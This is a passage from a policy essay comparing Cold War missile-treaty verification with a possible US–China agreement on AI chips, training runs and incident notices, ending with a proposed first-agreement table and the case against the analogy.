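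China also has a reason the Soviet Union lacked to refuse a data exchange. The United States restricts which chips China can buy, so a Chinese declaration of its chips would show American officials how well the restrictions were working. If the declaration included serial numbers, it might also show which supplier had broken them. China already keeps the size of its nuclear arsenal secret to protect a weaker force, and it could make a similar argument about chips. Washington has kept export controls out of the talks, although relief from them is what China would most want in exchange for its data.

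### Notifications of shipments and training runs

Chips can have serial numbers, as missiles did under New START, and a shipment between declared data centres could change two entries in a shared database.

Reporting every replacement of an AI chip would take many more notifications than reporting on nuclear arms did. The United States and Russia exchanged about 20,000 notifications in nine years. A single big data centre may hold 100,000 chips, and if 5 per cent of them failed each year, its staff would replace about 14 a day. It would make more sense to track whole racks, the cabinets that hold several dozen chips each, and to report repairs in the six-monthly update.

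Chip failures would also make cheating easier to hide. Inspectors would have to accept small discrepancies or constantly dispute them. If each side had two million declared chips and the agreement tolerated an error of 1 per cent, 20,000 chips could go missing on either side without consequences. By the table's arithmetic, those chips could finish a run of 10²⁶ operations in about five months if someone brought them together. The neutron test for the SS-25 could allow a much wider margin, because an SS-20 would normally have exceeded it easily.

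An agreement that requires notification of training runs would have to define what counts as a run. A developer could split one run into several, each below the notification threshold, or improve a finished model through a long series of smaller runs. SALT II's 5 per cent rule for new types of missile was crude but measurable, and nobody has an equivalent measure of how much a model has changed.

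### Counting chips at short notice

An inspector could count racks more easily than re-entry vehicles. A full rack can weigh more than a tonne and needs heavy cabling and often cooling-water pipes, so staff could not clear a large hall in the few hours between the naming of a site and the inspectors' arrival. The host could restrict movement out of the building, as Russia had to do within an hour at a missile base. The inspectors could then pick some racks at random and check their serial numbers against the database, using the same sampling arithmetic as for missiles.

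The count would establish how many chips were in the building but not what they were computing. An inspector who saw three re-entry vehicles on a missile had learned what the treaty limited, whereas a rack of chips looks the same whether it is forecasting the weather or training a banned model. Inspectors also could not expect to catch a banned run in progress. Under the INF rules, a host had at least 20 hours' warning of an inspection, and in that time 100,000 chips could finish a run of 10²⁴ operations nearly three times.

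The host would also worry that inspectors might steal secrets. Covers and escorts protected secrets at missile bases, and they would protect the layout of a data hall well enough. But the most valuable secret is the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, and a thief with access to the network could copy them without removing any equipment. Inspectors would therefore probably have to work without any electronic connection to the machines. They could still count the chips, but they would lose most ways of finding out what the chips had done.

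### At the chip factory

If AI chips are hard to find once they have spread across a country, it may be better to count them as they are made. START I's monitors counted mobile missiles this way at Votkinsk. Very few plants can make the most advanced AI chips, and each depends on a small number of suppliers for machines and memory. An agreement could track those supplies as well. The United States sought similar monitoring of the Soviet plants that made solid-fuel rocket motors, but gave up that demand.

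The most obvious difference between missiles and AI chips is size. An AI chip fits in a coat pocket, so inspectors at a factory gate could not rely on a measuring pole, as the Soviet team at Magna did. They would have to work inside the factory, counting silicon wafers and finished chips at each step and checking that the losses were plausible, which would expose far more of the manufacturer's methods.

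Geography is probably the greater obstacle. Factories in Taiwan make most of the advanced chips that American companies design. China claims Taiwan as its territory, and Taiwan's government seems very unlikely to admit Chinese inspectors under a treaty between Beijing and Washington. American inspectors, meanwhile, would have access to factories in China. The negotiators of INF and START I addressed a milder version of this imbalance by opening Magna and then Promontory to Soviet inspectors, although neither site was truly equivalent to Votkinsk. An American chip plant could serve the same purpose, but China would be giving up real information in return for symbolic access.

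Factory monitoring would also miss every chip made before it began. This would matter less over time, because chips wear out and newer ones do much more work for the same electricity. But if the agreement slowed chip production, the old ones would keep their value for longer.

### Logs in place of telemetry

To learn what chips have computed, a government would need something like the telemetry tapes exchanged under START I. A data centre could keep a log of each large run and share enough of it to show that the run matched the owner's declaration.

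Suppose a developer saves a copy of its model every hour during a run and each time sends the other government a digital fingerprint, a short code that would change if anyone altered the copy. The codes reveal nothing about the model. Months later, inspectors choose one hour at random. The developer loads the copy from the start of that hour onto machines that both sides have examined, repeats the hour's work and compares the result with the next saved copy. If the two agree closely enough, the developer's record of that hour was accurate. The inspectors do not need to see the weights, just as American inspectors at Votkinsk could view only a slice of a missile.

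This would be quite a strong check on a run that appeared in the log, but it would not reveal a run that the owner had left out. Under START I, the Americans could partly address that problem by intercepting a missile's signals themselves, because it had to fly through the open air. A computation inside a building sends no such signal. Satellites may detect how much heat a site gives off, but not what the work was for. The monitoring devices proposed by Baker and his colleagues are meant to fill this gap by recording activity at the chips themselves, where the owner would find it harder to interfere. The falsified logs at Hugging Face suggest that interference may not come only from the owner.

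### A commission, and what it could not fix

The standing commission would need the least adaptation. The missile commissions could change technical details without another Senate vote, and an AI agreement would need to change its details more often. A commission could decide how many standard chips a new model counted as, or lower the threshold for reporting a run when developers learned to do more with less computing.

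A treasury secretary and a vice-premier lead the present US–China arrangement. It operates within the structure for trade talks, where the two governments are also fighting over chips, and is not yet a body like the missile commissions. Those commissions had technical staff who could spend months on the dimensions of a warhead cover while their governments quarrelled about other things. Triolo thinks the incident channel would need its own technical staff.

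Even a good commission could not solve the problem of copying. Inspectors who watched a crew blow up a missile knew it was gone, but a deleted model may still have a copy elsewhere. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard drive. Unlike the hidden missile in Nitze's argument, a hidden model does not decay, and its owner can test it on any suitable computer. It would still fall behind newer models, and serving many users would take a lot of chips, so an agreement would do better to limit computing than possession of models.

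### Does data exchange grow into inspection?

The missile treaties can be read as a progression from satellite monitoring to declared numbers to inspections. On this reading, the United States and China should begin with a modest exchange of data and expect inspections to follow as trust grows.

There is some evidence that earlier agreements made later inspections easier. START I used most of the INF inspection methods and often the same inspectors. New START could manage with fewer inspections and no factory monitors partly because the Americans had been following Russian mobile missiles for 15 years. The Stockholm Document got Soviet officers used to inspections of military exercises a year before they had to show inspectors an SS-20.

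The early steps in verification did not lead to the later ones in any obvious way. The two sides relied on remote monitoring from 1972 to 1987, and the SALT II data base of 1979 led to no inspections. Inspections came when Gorbachev changed Soviet policy, and within about a year foreign officers were inside missile bases. The poor state of relations in 1983 suggests that trust had not been building steadily through the SALT years. After 2020 the process reversed, and three decades of cooperation did not save either the inspections or the data exchange.

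I would put more weight on preparation than on trust. Earlier experience determined how much the two governments could do with the political opening of 1987, and how quickly, though it did not create that opening. Where they had prepared little, they lost time. The INF commission, for example, finished the main rulebook only after inspectors had been at work for almost 18 months. This fits Baker's advice to build an incomplete system early, and it is a reason to begin with data exchange even if data exchange never leads to inspection by itself.

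There may not be much time to develop inspections for AI. The first inspections of Soviet missiles came 16 years after SALT I, and an equal wait from 2026 would last until 2042. AI would also change more than missiles did. If the computing needed to reach a given ability halved every year, then after five years a training run at an unchanged limit would achieve what had once taken 32 times as much computing. START I took more than three years to enter into force after it was signed, and an AI limit negotiated at that pace could be out of date before anyone had checked compliance.

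Missile launch notices continued after the suspension of New START because they came under a separate agreement. An AI incident channel would also be safer under its own agreement, separate from the trade talks and any later limit on computing.

### A first agreement

The table outlines what the two governments could plausibly sign without the kind of inspections China has refused for its nuclear forces. The figures are illustrative.

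| Provision | Terms | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Incident notices | Within 24 hours of learning that an AI system has broken into computers in the other country or disrupted a vital service there | The 1988 agreement on missile launches |
| Declarations | Every six months: each data centre above 50 megawatts, its location, owner, power supply and number of standard chips | The START I memorandum |
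| No concealment | No interference with satellites, and no new covers over cooling or power equipment at declared sites | SALT I |
| Notices of large runs | Within 30 days after a run of more than 10²⁶ operations: the site, dates and total computing | START I notifications |
| Practice visits | One a year in each country, at a site the host chooses, to try out ways of counting racks | The mock inspections of 1988 |
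| Commission | Two sessions a year, and a special session within 14 days of a request | The New START commission |

The agreement would need to define clearly which incidents require a notice. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that the governments would probably focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents during research from deliberate attacks. A first agreement should probably cover only accidents, since a government that had ordered an attack would not announce it.

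The two sides could also agree on what developers must do before they release a system, a subject Gilad Abiri proposed in the Chinese magazine Caixin in November 2026. Each government could enforce these duties on its own companies and show the other its rules and some test results. This would require no inspectors, but neither side would know how strictly the other applied the rules.

The agreement would miss a great deal. A 49-megawatt data centre would not appear in the declarations, yet it could hold about 35,000 H100s and finish a run of 10²⁶ operations in under three months, or faster with newer chips. A government could understate the number of chips at a declared site or describe a large run as several small ones, and the practice visits would not expose either because the host would choose the site. The agreement would also fail to reveal copied weights, computing rented through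 a third country, or an incident that a company had kept from its own government.

The two governments would get a set of official figures that each would have to defend in any later argument, as with SALT II's data base. They would also have worked out by then what they meant by a chip, a site and a run.

### The case against the analogy

Sceptics can fairly say that missiles were close to an ideal subject for inspection. Governments owned them, they had no civilian use, and each one took up a silo or a truck. AI is the opposite in all three respects. Sceptics can add that by 1987 both sides had far more missiles than they needed, so they could give some up without losing much. In AI, the US and Chinese governments both still want to win. Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) reports that Trump said in November that "Whoever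 wins SI wins", where SI stands for super intelligence. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said in the VOA article that China is close enough behind to believe it can catch up. He thought September's modest results might be near the limit of what the relationship could bear.

The hardest objection to answer concerns Nitze's standard of effective verification. A few extra missiles made little difference between countries with thousands of warheads, so inspecting a sample was enough. If the superintelligence draft is right about the danger, one hidden project could matter more than everything on the declared list, and sampling would be far from adequate. If the draft is wrong, small violations matter less, but the case for a strict limit is also weaker. The missile treaties never had to meet such a demanding standard, so their success is poor evidence that it can be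 met.

That is a strong argument against signing a limit on AI training now and trusting inspectors to enforce it. It is a much weaker argument against incident notices or data exchange, because nobody would rely on them to prevent a catastrophe. The United States and Russia still notify each other of missile launches, though neither has let the other's inspectors count its warheads since 2020.
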